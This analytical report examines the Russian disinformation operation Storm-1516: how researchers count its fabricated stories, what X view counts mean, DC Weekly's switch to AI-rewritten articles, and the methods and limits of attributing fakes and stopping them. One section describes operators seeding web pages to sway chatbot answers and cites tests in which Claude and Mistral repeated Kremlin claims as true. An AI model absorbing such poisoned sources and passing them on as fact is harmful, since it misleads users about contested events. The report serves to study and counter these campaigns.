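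VIGINUM and Bloomberg count almost the same thing. VIGINUM's "operation" is roughly one fabricated story plus the videos, documents and posts that support it. Bloomberg's total is higher largely because it covers another 13 months. If both teams used the same criteria, the operators released about four stories a month until early March 2025 and about eight a month after that. The subjects also match fairly well. In VIGINUM's study, 35 of the 77 operations (45 percent) targeted Ukraine, and Meduza puts Bloomberg's share at more than 40 percent.

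NewsGuard counts false claims that its analysts have debunked. Euromaidan Press reports its total as 44, with 24 from 2025 and 20 from 2024 or earlier. VIGINUM had found 35 operations against Ukraine by early March 2025, so NewsGuard probably left out some stories that hardly spread. The two counts are much closer for the United States. NewsGuard counted 11 claims in 2024, and VIGINUM found at least 12 operations against that year's election.

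The figure of 44 also leaves out most of what NewsGuard found in 2025. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted 30 claims about France and Germany that year, up from 12 in 2024, along with 25 about Ukraine and one about the United States. They link the change to aid for Ukraine, since American aid fell by 99 percent in 2025 while European military aid rose.

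Gnida Project doesn't publish an overall total, but it dates ten new stories in Armenia to May 2026. It is therefore plausible that the number of campaigns there grew from Bloomberg's April count to DFRLab's 45 by June.

The Center for Countering Disinformation's count of 191 operations is the hardest to compare with the other figures. The Odessa Journal reports that these operations had at least 84.5 million views, an average of about 440,000 each. But NewsGuard reports that 30 claims about France and Germany in 2025 drew 244 million views on X alone. Either the Center missed most of those stories or it measured views very differently.

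The European Union's diplomatic service counts even more broadly, including cases of information manipulation by any foreign actor. According to UNN's *Russia is increasing the scale of AI-powered attacks*, 147 of the service's 540 cases in 2025 involved AI, three times as many as the year before. The service attributed only about 30 percent of the 540 cases to Russia, and the article doesn't give Storm-1516's share.

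Counting articles rather than stories produces much larger numbers. According to The Economist, before the operators released the fake report linking Emmanuel Macron to Jeffrey Epstein, they set up 91 other articles under the same stolen byline to make it look credible. Bloomberg would count this as one story, but it involved 92 articles.

### What a view on X measures

The view totals published for Storm-1516 stories appear to be views of posts, which X measures separately from how much of a video people watch. X adds a view when a logged-in user sees a post, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile. X's *About view counts* says that one person can count more than once and that authors add to the total by looking at their own posts. X's developer guide defines the equivalent measure as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, so someone who scrolls past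 a video without playing it can add a view.

Researchers usually add up the views of every post they find about a story. The claim about Macron and Epstein had 20.4 million views across 38,000 posts, an average of about 540 each. That total could mean 20 million people saw it once or two million saw it ten times.

A few posts often account for much of a fake's views. In November 2025 the operators released a video in the style of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau. The video claimed that investigators had found $14 million in cash and foreign passports for President Zelensky, and it got 4 million views across 4,300 posts. A post by one pro-Kremlin account got 1.8 million views in a day. If the total includes that post, the others averaged only about 500 views each.

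Bots can inflate these totals in two ways. A bot uses a logged-in account, so its own visits may count as views unless X filters them out. Bots can also repost a story many times, which makes it look popular and may lead X to show it to more people.

Paid posts, by contrast, may reach real people. The operators have bought access to somebody's followers, so the view count mostly reflects how many followers that person has. The administrator of AlphaFox78 admitted taking about $100 a post, so a large audience can be very cheap. Accounts can also pay X for a blue checkmark, which makes their posts more visible. Johnny Midnight, an account with a checkmark and more than 630,000 followers, has posted almost 60 Storm-1516 stories, more than any other account.

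X's features can also help fakes spread. In July 2026, Cazadores de Fake News' *ATAFIMI Monitoring Report* (2026) described a Russian-language post about the invented memoir by Péter Magyar's former wife. The post reached a million views, partly because X automatically translated it for people who don't read Russian.

View counts also miss some people. X doesn't count views of posts embedded in other websites, or people who see a screenshot on Telegram or hear the story from a friend. The counts are still useful for comparing stories on the same platform. The claims about France and Germany averaged about 8 million views each, and the Armenian campaigns in DFRLab's sample averaged about 10 million.

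### The 86 million views of the Burj Khalifa story

The Social Design Agency put views of the false story about Zelensky's mother's apartment at about 86 million. That is many times higher than these averages and slightly more than the Center's minimum for all 191 of its Russian operations combined. Bloomberg found the figure in a set of 73 internal documents from 2023 to 2026, according to Babel. The agency's report dates from a week after the story first appeared, so the story would have needed about 12 million views a day.

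It is unclear what the agency counted to reach 86 million. The report's count also included items in Russian media and blogs, so the figure may include readers of Russian news sites and Telegram channels. It could also be an estimate of everyone who might have seen one of the items. If much of the audience was Russian, the figure is little help in judging whether the story reached voters in the countries that pay for Ukraine's defence.

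The report's writers also had a reason to choose a flattering number. Gnida Project attributes the report to Storm-1516's own team, and an official in Russia's Presidential Administration was passing such reports on. Contractors who want more work would be unlikely to disclose that most of their "views" came from people scrolling past.

The reports also emphasize refutations and how many people saw them. A propagandist may see a denial as publicity, because it repeats the claim to people who hadn't heard it. This emphasis doesn't prove that the 86 million includes readers of fact-checks. If it does, some of those people first heard of the apartment from an article explaining that the purchase never happened.

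The reports' more modest claim is that 17 to 19 "counterparties", apparently the people or accounts that spread the material, got millions of views. This is easier to believe, because single posts by large accounts have had more than a million views on other Storm-1516 stories, so a group of that size could easily reach several million.

### The yachts bought with stolen aid

View counts are a poor measure of the influence of the 2023 story that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts with stolen military aid, because they count a senator the same as any other viewer. Brokers involved in selling the yachts denied the story.

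The operators laundered the story through DC Weekly. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative propaganda* that tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, shared it. According to Facta, JD Vance cited the story as a reason to oppose further support for Ukraine and was among the Republicans who voted against an aid package on 6 December 2023.

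The story reached Congress without a deepfake. It was about military aid and the supposed theft of American taxpayers' money, so it was useful to politicians already arguing about whether to send more aid.

### Chatbots and AI search summaries

People can also come across a fake in an AI chatbot's answer, which view counts on X don't include. In March 2025 NewsGuard found that four leading chatbots repeated as fact the claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The claim came from a staged Storm-1516 video, but narrative laundering had made it look like ordinary news, and the chatbots cited articles on the Pravda network, the group of sites that republishes Russian propaganda.

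Google's AI summary similarly repeated a counterfeit *Le Point* report. Both tests show that AI tools can repeat false claims, but each test concerned a single claim, so neither shows how often this happens.

GDI, a group that studies online disinformation, ran a larger test for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked two language models about "data voids", subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream news outlets hardly cover. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had falsely reported that it had.

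The researchers assessed 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent, though a model can repeat a claim in order to reject it. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent, or about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's. Claude warned about the claim or contradicted it in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 percent for Mistral.

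The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and it sometimes answered that Russia had taken the village and sometimes that there was no evidence of this. If they asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, and a few unusual questions could have changed the percentages a lot.

These rates don't apply directly to Storm-1516, because GDI tested Kremlin-aligned claims in general and deliberately chose ones with little reliable coverage. A search about the Bugatti story would quickly find the carmaker's denial. A search about a new fake is more likely to mislead, because the operators' articles may be the only ones on the subject for the first few hours.

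Fake sites may not be the main way these claims get into chatbots' answers. GDI repeated part of its test on Claude after blocking 191 sites that it linked to hostile states. Those sites almost vanished from the search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the models may have picked up the same claims from other sources.

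Russian operators clearly think influencing chatbots is worth the effort. The Social Design Agency planned about 200,000 web pages for a campaign in Germany, partly to influence AI answers. John Mark Dougan also hoped his sites would influence chatbots, but Wannenmacher points out that the leaked files don't prove Dougan manipulated any well-known one.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

Researchers could identify when DC Weekly's operators started using a language model and so could compare the propaganda site before and after the change. Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023.

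Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. After that date, the articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures often matched those in articles from Fox News or Russian state media. One of the first rewritten articles ended with a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

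#### More articles on more subjects

After the site started using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier period before the drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

Notes left in the text show that, besides rewriting source articles, the model scored them for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to use. It gave a score of 75 to a Fox News report about alleged abuses by the American tax authority.

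The researchers then tested whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. They used a statistical model that describes every article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated each article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread across them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split equally between two topics has an entropy of about 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 before the change to 0.45 afterwards.

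Wack and colleagues take this as a sign of greater diversity, but the measure averages how mixed the topics are within each article. A site with 28 articles, each about a different topic, would score 0 even though it covered 28 topics. The change in sources is better evidence that the site's range widened. The operators could use a model to translate Russian reports and give mainstream articles a political slant, so they no longer had to copy from outlets that already shared their views.

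The subjects also changed. The researchers used a second model to score how strongly each article concerned a topic, from 0 to 1. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell. More coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel didn't account for these increases. The operators may have wanted these subjects, or the subjects may have come with the new sources.

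#### Were the articles as persuasive?

To find out, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults online. One group read articles from before the change and the other read articles from after it. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main argument, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and how credible they found the website.

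Articles from both periods substantially increased readers' agreement with their arguments. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible with either set of articles (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.513), and they were no less willing to share the AI-written ones.

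This means the operators could publish far more without a measurable loss of quality, but it doesn't mean AI made the propaganda more persuasive. The researchers took their measure of persuasion largely from Goldstein, Chao and colleagues' *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They reached a similar conclusion to that paper, using AI-written articles that a real influence operation had published.

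The survey tested a best case for the propagandists. Participants had agreed to read an article, whereas most people who see a link to one on X never open it. Participants also gave their opinion immediately after reading, so the survey can't show whether anyone still held it a week later. But GPT-3 is now a very old model, and a current one might be more persuasive.

### Does the result apply to video?

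The finding about quantity probably applies in part. With AI, the operators can make a video without finding an actor or recording a new narration. But a rewritten article is ready to publish, while a video about a scandal still needs a plausible claim, forged evidence and people to spread it. The 2.4-fold increase is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI increased the number of fabricated stories.

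The finding about persuasion is harder to apply to Storm-1516's videos. The survey used articles about the war, many of them based on real reports, and the model kept most of the original facts and arguments. The videos usually depend on viewers believing one person. A stiff face or an odd voice could ruin the effect, though a convincing witness might persuade people more than an article could.

A proper test would show some people an acted video and others an AI-generated version of the same accusation. As far as is publicly known, nobody has run such a test with Storm-1516's material. The acted videos were often poor, so the generated ones wouldn't need to be very good to match them.

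### The dispute over effect

Sceptics argue that large view counts are weak evidence of influence. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020), by Ben Nimmo, discusses the widely quoted figure of 126 million people who may have seen posts by Yevgeny Prigozhin's troll factory. It doesn't show how often each person saw the posts, or whether the messages reached anyone who wasn't on social media. Isolating the effect on opinion is harder still, because many other things shape people's views of a war or a politician.

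The case of a smaller Russian project supports the sceptics. REST Media, an anonymous "analytical" site based in Serbia, long used Storm-1516's distribution network to promote its articles. It closed in March 2026, blaming "sustained and coordinated pressure". Gnida Project reports that most of the site's articles had fewer than a thousand views. Readers may find sober analysis less appealing than an invented sex scandal, but the case shows that the network can't create an audience for everything it promotes.

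The 86 million views are another reason for doubt, because if officials in Moscow judge the operation by view counts, it could keep its funding for years without changing many minds.

One reply is that the operators may not need people to believe any particular story. A French official told Huet and colleagues that Storm-1516 tries to "give us a bad image of ourselves, to weaken our morale". Repeated stories about corrupt leaders might make people more cynical even if they forget or reject each one. This is possible but very hard to test, and almost any outcome could seem to fit it.

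Politicians have repeated the stories, Vance and Greene in the United States and Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland. They have far larger audiences than a throwaway account, and their supporters may trust them. A fake can therefore affect a political debate even if few of the people who saw the original post believed it.

Politicians repeated the yacht story, but that doesn't prove it changed their minds. Other Republicans also voted against the aid package, and Vance may well have opposed it without the story. The story could still have helped him make his case to voters who were undecided about the aid, but nobody has measured how many it persuaded.

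## How are the fakes recognised, and what has been done to stop them?

Investigators have to work out whether a suspicious video is fake and who made it. Evidence that answers one question often doesn't help answer the other.

In July 2024, a video showed a man dressed as a Hamas fighter threatening the Paris Olympics and lifting a mannequin's head spattered with fake blood. On Telegram, where Hamas usually publishes its videos, Hamas official Izzat al-Risheq denied that it came from the group, according to The New Arab's *Fake Hamas Olympics threat video linked to 'Russian disinformation', says Microsoft*. His denial made it more likely that the video was fake but did not identify who made it.

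Microsoft's researchers compared the 2024 video with older ones. According to JTA's *Researchers debunk viral video appearing to show Hamas member* (2024), it closely resembled an October 2023 clip in which a supposed Hamas fighter thanked Ukraine for weapons, and Russian propagandists had spread both. The matching outfit and background are good evidence that the same people made the two videos, but they link the 2024 video to Storm-1516 only if Storm-1516 made the 2023 clip.

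### Is the video fake?

The simplest method is to check the people, places and documents in the story. KBSF-TV doesn't exist, the number on the Burj Khalifa contract belonged to a different plot, and the State Department had no record of Tim Walz's supposed exchange student. These checks needed no special software and would have been no harder if the video had looked perfect. They work less well on accusations about private life. Judit Varga could deny writing a memoir, but public records couldn't show what happened in her marriage.

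A reverse image search looks for close matches to a picture online, so it can trace a reused picture to its original. But finding no match doesn't show that a picture is genuine, because an actor may have posed for it or software may have generated it.

Forensic tools look for patterns that AI generators leave in sound and images, and score each clip on them. Hive's tool gave the two James Talarico videos more than 99 percent. These scores measure how strongly a clip resembles the AI-generated examples the tool was trained on, not the chance that the clip is fake. The tool's error rate is a separate figure, and its meaning depends on which videos people check.

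Suppose a tool catches 95 percent of generated videos and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. A newsroom runs it on 1,000 videos, 20 of them generated. The tool flags 19 of the generated videos, but also 49 of the 980 genuine ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. If half the videos were generated, 95 percent of its flags would be correct. Detectors are therefore much more useful on a video that is already suspicious for other reasons, such as an unknown source making a serious accusation just before an election.

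Experts can also disagree about a single clip, as they did about the Matthew Metro video. No detector can expose a purely staged scene, such as the torn ballots in Pennsylvania.

### Did Storm-1516 make it?

A fake's style is the quickest clue to who made it, but also the easiest to misread. DisinfoWatch's *Russia's Storm-1516 fabricates Ukrainian threat to Erika Kirk* attributes to Storm-1516 a video in which three supposed Ukrainian soldiers threaten the widow of the American activist Charlie Kirk. It does so partly because the men speak Ukrainian with a strong Russian accent, and partly because the operation is known for staged videos with actors.

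Both points are weak on their own. Many Ukrainians grew up speaking Russian, so the accent doesn't show that the men were not Ukrainian. Other Russian operations also fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers, so the evidence fits Storm-1516 but would also fit several of them.

The accounts that post a story first are a more specific sign of Storm-1516. DFRLab attributed the Baltic campaign of summer 2026 largely because accounts with a history of spreading Storm-1516 stories had started or helped spread all four falsehoods. @ROYALMRBADNEWS posted early versions of two. @camaradamachado, apparently the account of Raphael Machado, the Brazilian nationalist whom Daniel Gugger named as his supplier, posted an early version of another. DFRLab also cites the cloned news sites as typical of the operation, but they are weaker evidence than the accounts because Doppelganger has cloned news sites for years.

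Servers and web addresses can link a site to its operators even when its content is new. Before France's 2024 parliamentary election, somebody copied the website of Ensemble, President Macron's coalition, and offered a €100 "Macron bonus" in return for votes. VIGINUM found the copy on two internet addresses that it also linked to a fake Berlin newspaper. The site for Zelensky's supposed casino hotel in Cyprus had used addresses a few numbers away. VIGINUM attributed the copy to CopyCop with high confidence, and Microsoft and Recorded Future reached the same conclusion.

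A shared address isn't always this informative, because hosting companies often put many unrelated customers on one machine. Investigators need to know how unusual a match is before treating it as evidence.

### How DFRLab investigated the Armenian campaign

DFRLab and CivilNet studied the campaign against Armenia by collecting more than 1,650 original posts on X about 45 fabricated stories. They mapped over 450 accounts by linking any two that had posted about the same story, then looked for pairs that had done so at least five times. They found a distinct group of closely connected accounts, many of which had also posted about elections in other countries.

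People with similar politics might repeatedly share the same stories without any coordination, so the researchers also compared the wording. They gave each word or pair of words a weight:

weight = frequency in the post × log(N / n)

Here N is the total number of posts and n is the number that contain the term. A name that appears in every post gets a weight of zero, because log(1) = 0, while a rare phrase gets a high weight. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of every two posts about the same story:

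similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The letters a and b stand for the two posts' lists of weights. Identical posts score 1, and posts with no terms in common score 0. Two posts that each contain five equally weighted terms score 0.8 if they share four of them and 0.6 if they share three. DFRLab treated anything above 0.75 as a sign of coordination.

Six accounts each covered between eight and twelve stories in nearly identical messages. Two of them used exactly the same text only twice, which DFRLab interprets as coordinated but not automated posting. One account could also have copied another and changed a few words. DFRLab acknowledges that people writing about the same event tend to use similar vocabulary, and that machine translation of 56 of the 529 messages may have raised some similarity scores.

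The timing of the posts makes coincidence less likely. Accounts in several countries, including Ecuador, Uganda and the Philippines, shared stories about Armenian domestic politics within minutes of each other. One account posted about the alleged poisoning of a former prisoner in English, Spanish and French within seven minutes.

#### The websites

To link websites, the researchers ranked technical evidence by how hard it would be to explain as coincidence. The strongest signs were shared identifiers, such as an author account, email address or visitor-tracking code. Shared server addresses, images and page designs counted as supporting evidence. Use of the same hosting company or popular software could back up other findings but could never link sites by itself.

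DFRLab first examined a dozen English- and French-language sites connected with Storm-1516 stories and linked ten of them. Two, Armenia Daily and Daily Armenia, shared a registered author and both relaunched in October 2025. Their web addresses had belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel agency until about 2019. Search engines tend to trust old addresses more than new ones, which may be why the operators wanted them.

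Much of the remaining evidence for this group concerns page structure. Armenia Daily's pages were 88 percent similar to those of a site called Toronto Journal, whereas unrelated sites typically score below 50. But DFRLab traced the high scores to the same commercial design theme, with similar settings and add-ons, so the shared theme and the similar structure are largely one piece of evidence. A comparison with unrelated sites that had bought the same theme would show how strong that evidence is.

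The evidence for another group, of 18 Armenian-language sites, is much stronger. DFRLab chose them at random from a list that the research company CheckFirst had attributed to Storm-1516. Images on all 18 had short, apparently random file names that used a limited set of letters and digits, a few of them unusually often. DFRLab found this pattern on none of 43 other Armenian news sites, which included pro-Russian ones, and couldn't reproduce it with any of the publicly available naming tools it tried. The 18 sites used 16 different designs, so a shared website theme can't explain the pattern. The most likely explanation is that one custom program published to all of them.

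The sites also shared 476 image files, usually under different names. On 13 May 2026, the same picture appeared on 15 of them within about 45 minutes. It illustrated an article in which unnamed American journalists accused Nikol Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". From that day on, none of the 18 sites used the old naming pattern, and it is very unlikely that independent editors would all have made that change at once.

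The technical evidence shows that each group of sites has a common operator, but DFRLab says it doesn't by itself connect either group to Storm-1516. That connection depends on the stories the sites published, the accounts that spread them and, for the second group, CheckFirst's earlier work. If CheckFirst was wrong, DFRLab found a real network but attributed it to the wrong operation.

The researchers ran the same tests on the Turkish outlets that had published many of the stories and found no meaningful links, which shows that the method does not connect every site it examines. Two overlaps could have been mistaken for evidence of a covert network. *Aydınlık* and the Turkish edition of a Chinese state broadcaster shared a byline, which DFRLab attributed to ordinary syndication. *Aydınlık*, OdaTV and *Ulusal* had all used the same server address, but *Aydınlık* used it more than a year before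 the other two.

### Which signs will last?

Better video generators will remove many of the signs that viewers know best. Developers are trying to fix lips that don't match the words, stiff heads and strange blinking. Synthetic voices don't need an Eastern European accent. A generated witness can have a new face every time, so investigators will have fewer chances to recognise a performer, as they did with the "Hamas fighter". Better language models should also leave fewer Russian words in Armenian articles.

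Checks on the story itself should stay useful for longer as fakes improve. Even if the Talarico videos had been more convincing, the real Zyon Lewis could still have answered his phone and said he wasn't in them. A television station can still search its own archive, and the number on a forged contract can be checked against the land register.

Technical traces on websites last until the operators change them. The naming pattern on the Armenian sites disappeared eleven weeks before DFRLab published its study, so exposure can't have been the reason. Researchers have to publish enough evidence for others to check their work, but this also shows the operators what to fix and may make the next investigation harder.

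Accounts with large followings are harder to replace, because an audience takes years to build. They may be the most durable sign, but they can also mislead investigators, because the operators use them to promote other people's material. For example, the "analytical" site REST Media relied on Storm-1516's distributors, but DFRLab linked it to the propaganda outlet Rybar and the Serbian blogger Vesna Veizovic, and Gnida Project found evidence that supported this. An analyst who looked only at the accounts promoting REST Media might have attributed it to Storm-1516.

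The Burj Khalifa story caused a similar attribution problem. RFE/RL tied it to the Social Design Agency, while Bloomberg tied it to Storm-1516. Misattribution often starts when investigators find one participant and assume it did everything.

### X and the Johnny Midnight account

X banned Johnny Midnight, the most prolific spreader of Storm-1516 stories, after Bloomberg's reporters contacted the company's management. It reinstated the account a week later without comment, according to Meduza. X may have accepted an appeal or decided that the ban was a mistake, but outsiders can't tell whether it disputes the evidence or accepts it and allows such accounts anyway.

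On Bloomberg's Big Take podcast, Stephanie Baker said that X removed only about 20 frequent spreaders during the investigation. Bloomberg's list of stories covers every country the operation has targeted, whereas DFRLab mapped more than 450 accounts for Armenia alone. Not all of those accounts belong to the operators or take their money, but removing 20 would leave many others. Some of the most successful posts have also stayed online. RFE/RL found that Jim Ferguson's post about the Burj Khalifa apartment, with about 2 million views, and one by an account called Concerned Citizen, with 1.5 million, were both still up.

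Removing the accounts' verified status might not make much difference either. DFRLab compared two Armenian stories. Verified accounts made up 59 percent of the posters for one, which received 12.87 million views, and 30 percent for the other, which received 15.86 million. The stories had different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verified status, but a fake doesn't need verification to spread widely.

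The European Union fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and was still investigating the company in May 2026. In the quarter after the fine, Storm-1516 produced fake stories at twice the rate of the same quarter a year earlier. The fine may still influence X's decisions, but there is no clear sign that it slowed the operation.

### Community Notes

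X relies heavily on Community Notes, short corrections that users write and other users rate. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a note appears publicly only if people who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. The rule is meant to stop one political side from using notes against the other. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the notes, including some whose own posts received one.

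According to the Big Take podcast, fewer than 20 percent of the nearly 200 fakes that Bloomberg identified had a note, which would be fewer than 40. The podcast is also the source for the 20 account removals, and Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's written investigation mentions neither figure. It is unclear whether the percentage refers to stories or posts. This matters because a note on one post about a story may not help people who see the other 5,000 posts.

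Notes seem to work when they appear. Columbia Journalism Review cites a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that posts with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes, particularly if the note came early. But a 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 percent of notes never appeared, Fortune (2025) reports. Those that did took an average of 14 days, down from over 100 in 2022. The most popular post of the Metro video got 5.4 million views in its first 22 hours.

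Community Notes raters find it harder to agree on political subjects. After the first round of Los Angeles's mayoral election in June 2026, a post with 4.6 million views falsely claimed that the conservative candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting it, but none appeared because the raters couldn't agree, as DiResta describes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Nobody has linked the claim to Russia, but it is the kind that Storm-1516 makes. The facts in this case were easy to check, and a fake about a politician's private life gives raters even less to agree on.

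So the 20 percent may be due more to the consensus rule than to any particular leniency towards Russia. The rule protects users from partisan corrections, but it works worst on the subjects the operators choose.

### Removing accounts and websites

VIGINUM found that platforms had suspended few of the operation's throwaway accounts, even after journalists had exposed dozens of them. In several cases the operators deleted the accounts themselves or made them private after releasing a story, possibly to hinder investigation. Removal by a platform can also hinder investigation unless someone has archived the evidence first, as researchers now routinely do.

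Hosting companies and domain registrars have taken down some of the fake news sites. The counterfeit France-Soir site went offline within a day, but its story had already received more than a million views. Many of the French sites that Icard and colleagues studied also disappeared while the researchers were collecting articles from them. The operators responded by hosting spare copies at other addresses, and they registered more than 300 sites in 2025.

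The operators can easily replace a site that is taken down, because they run their own language models, which no AI company can switch off, and can fill a new site automatically. Since 2025 they have usually set up a separate site for each story, so they may have no further use for a site by the time a provider removes it.

Fake versions of small outlets are probably the hardest to catch quickly. A local paper is less likely than the BBC to have staff who look for copies of its site, and its readers have fewer other sources to check a story against. Defence24 reports that about 20 of the roughly 140 fake French sites found in 2025 imitated local media.

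### The closure of American monitoring units

Before the 2024 election, American intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia for the false accusations against Walz within a week. The government has since dismantled the units at the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the State Department that dealt with foreign disinformation, according to the Big Take podcast. These units included the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda.

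Officials have defended the closures on free-speech grounds. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, said internal documents proved the center had been "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, meaning that the government had used outside researchers to get Americans' posts removed. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta rejects the charge and says Rogers relied on screenshots taken out of context. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, the research project that Rogers called a proxy, so she knows the case well but is also defending her own work.

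Before this dispute, the law professor Jonathan Turley argued that the government "cannot do indirectly what it is prohibited from doing directly", according to InfluenceWatch's *The Twitter Files*. The American constitution protects most false political speech, and many people who repeat Storm-1516's stories are Americans who believe them. An official who asks X to delete their posts may be pressuring the company to do something the government couldn't legally order.

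That is a serious objection to asking platforms to remove posts, but a much weaker one to public warnings. When the intelligence agencies attributed the Walz material to Russia, nobody had to delete anything, and voters could make up their own minds. The government could have stopped contacting platforms about Americans' posts while still publishing what it knew about foreign operations.

The State Department has also acted against private researchers. It announced in 2025 that it would deny visas to people who had worked in disinformation research, fact-checking or content moderation, and accused them of "censorship of protected expression". Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *trust & safety* section, argues that private groups can't censor anyone unless they act for the government. He reports that a federal court ruled against the department in July 2026. The policy could have affected many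 of the people who investigate Storm-1516, since much of that work takes place in Europe.

The 2026 midterms gave some idea of the closures' effects. Graphika attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 the day after they appeared, so the public could learn who was probably responsible without waiting for the government. By the night before the vote, the main federal agencies had published no attribution of their own. But private researchers see only what is public or leaked. They can't intercept messages between Russian officers, and their attributions don't carry the same authority as the government's.

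### Output after sanctions

The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise on 31 December 2024. NewsGuard's counts of false claims about Ukraine and about France and Germany both rose in 2025, which suggests that the sanctions did not badly disrupt the operation. In November 2025, five false claims spread through 11,900 articles and posts with 43 million views, Euromaidan Press reports.

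In December 2025, the European Union sanctioned John Mark Dougan and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador. Over the next three months, the operators produced fake stories at twice the rate of early 2025. According to Hock, they still tried to stir up voters later in 2026, before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

Output might have grown even faster without sanctions, so these figures don't prove that they had no effect. Any effect was probably small, though, because sanctions mainly freeze foreign assets and stop people abroad from doing business with the target. Dougan lives in Moscow, had little money to freeze and found Chinese clients soon after he was sanctioned. The threat of prosecution might discourage some Americans and Europeans from taking money for posts, although payments of $100 through an intermediary are hard to trace. Sanctions also can't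 take away an AI server that the operators already have, or the free models that run on it.
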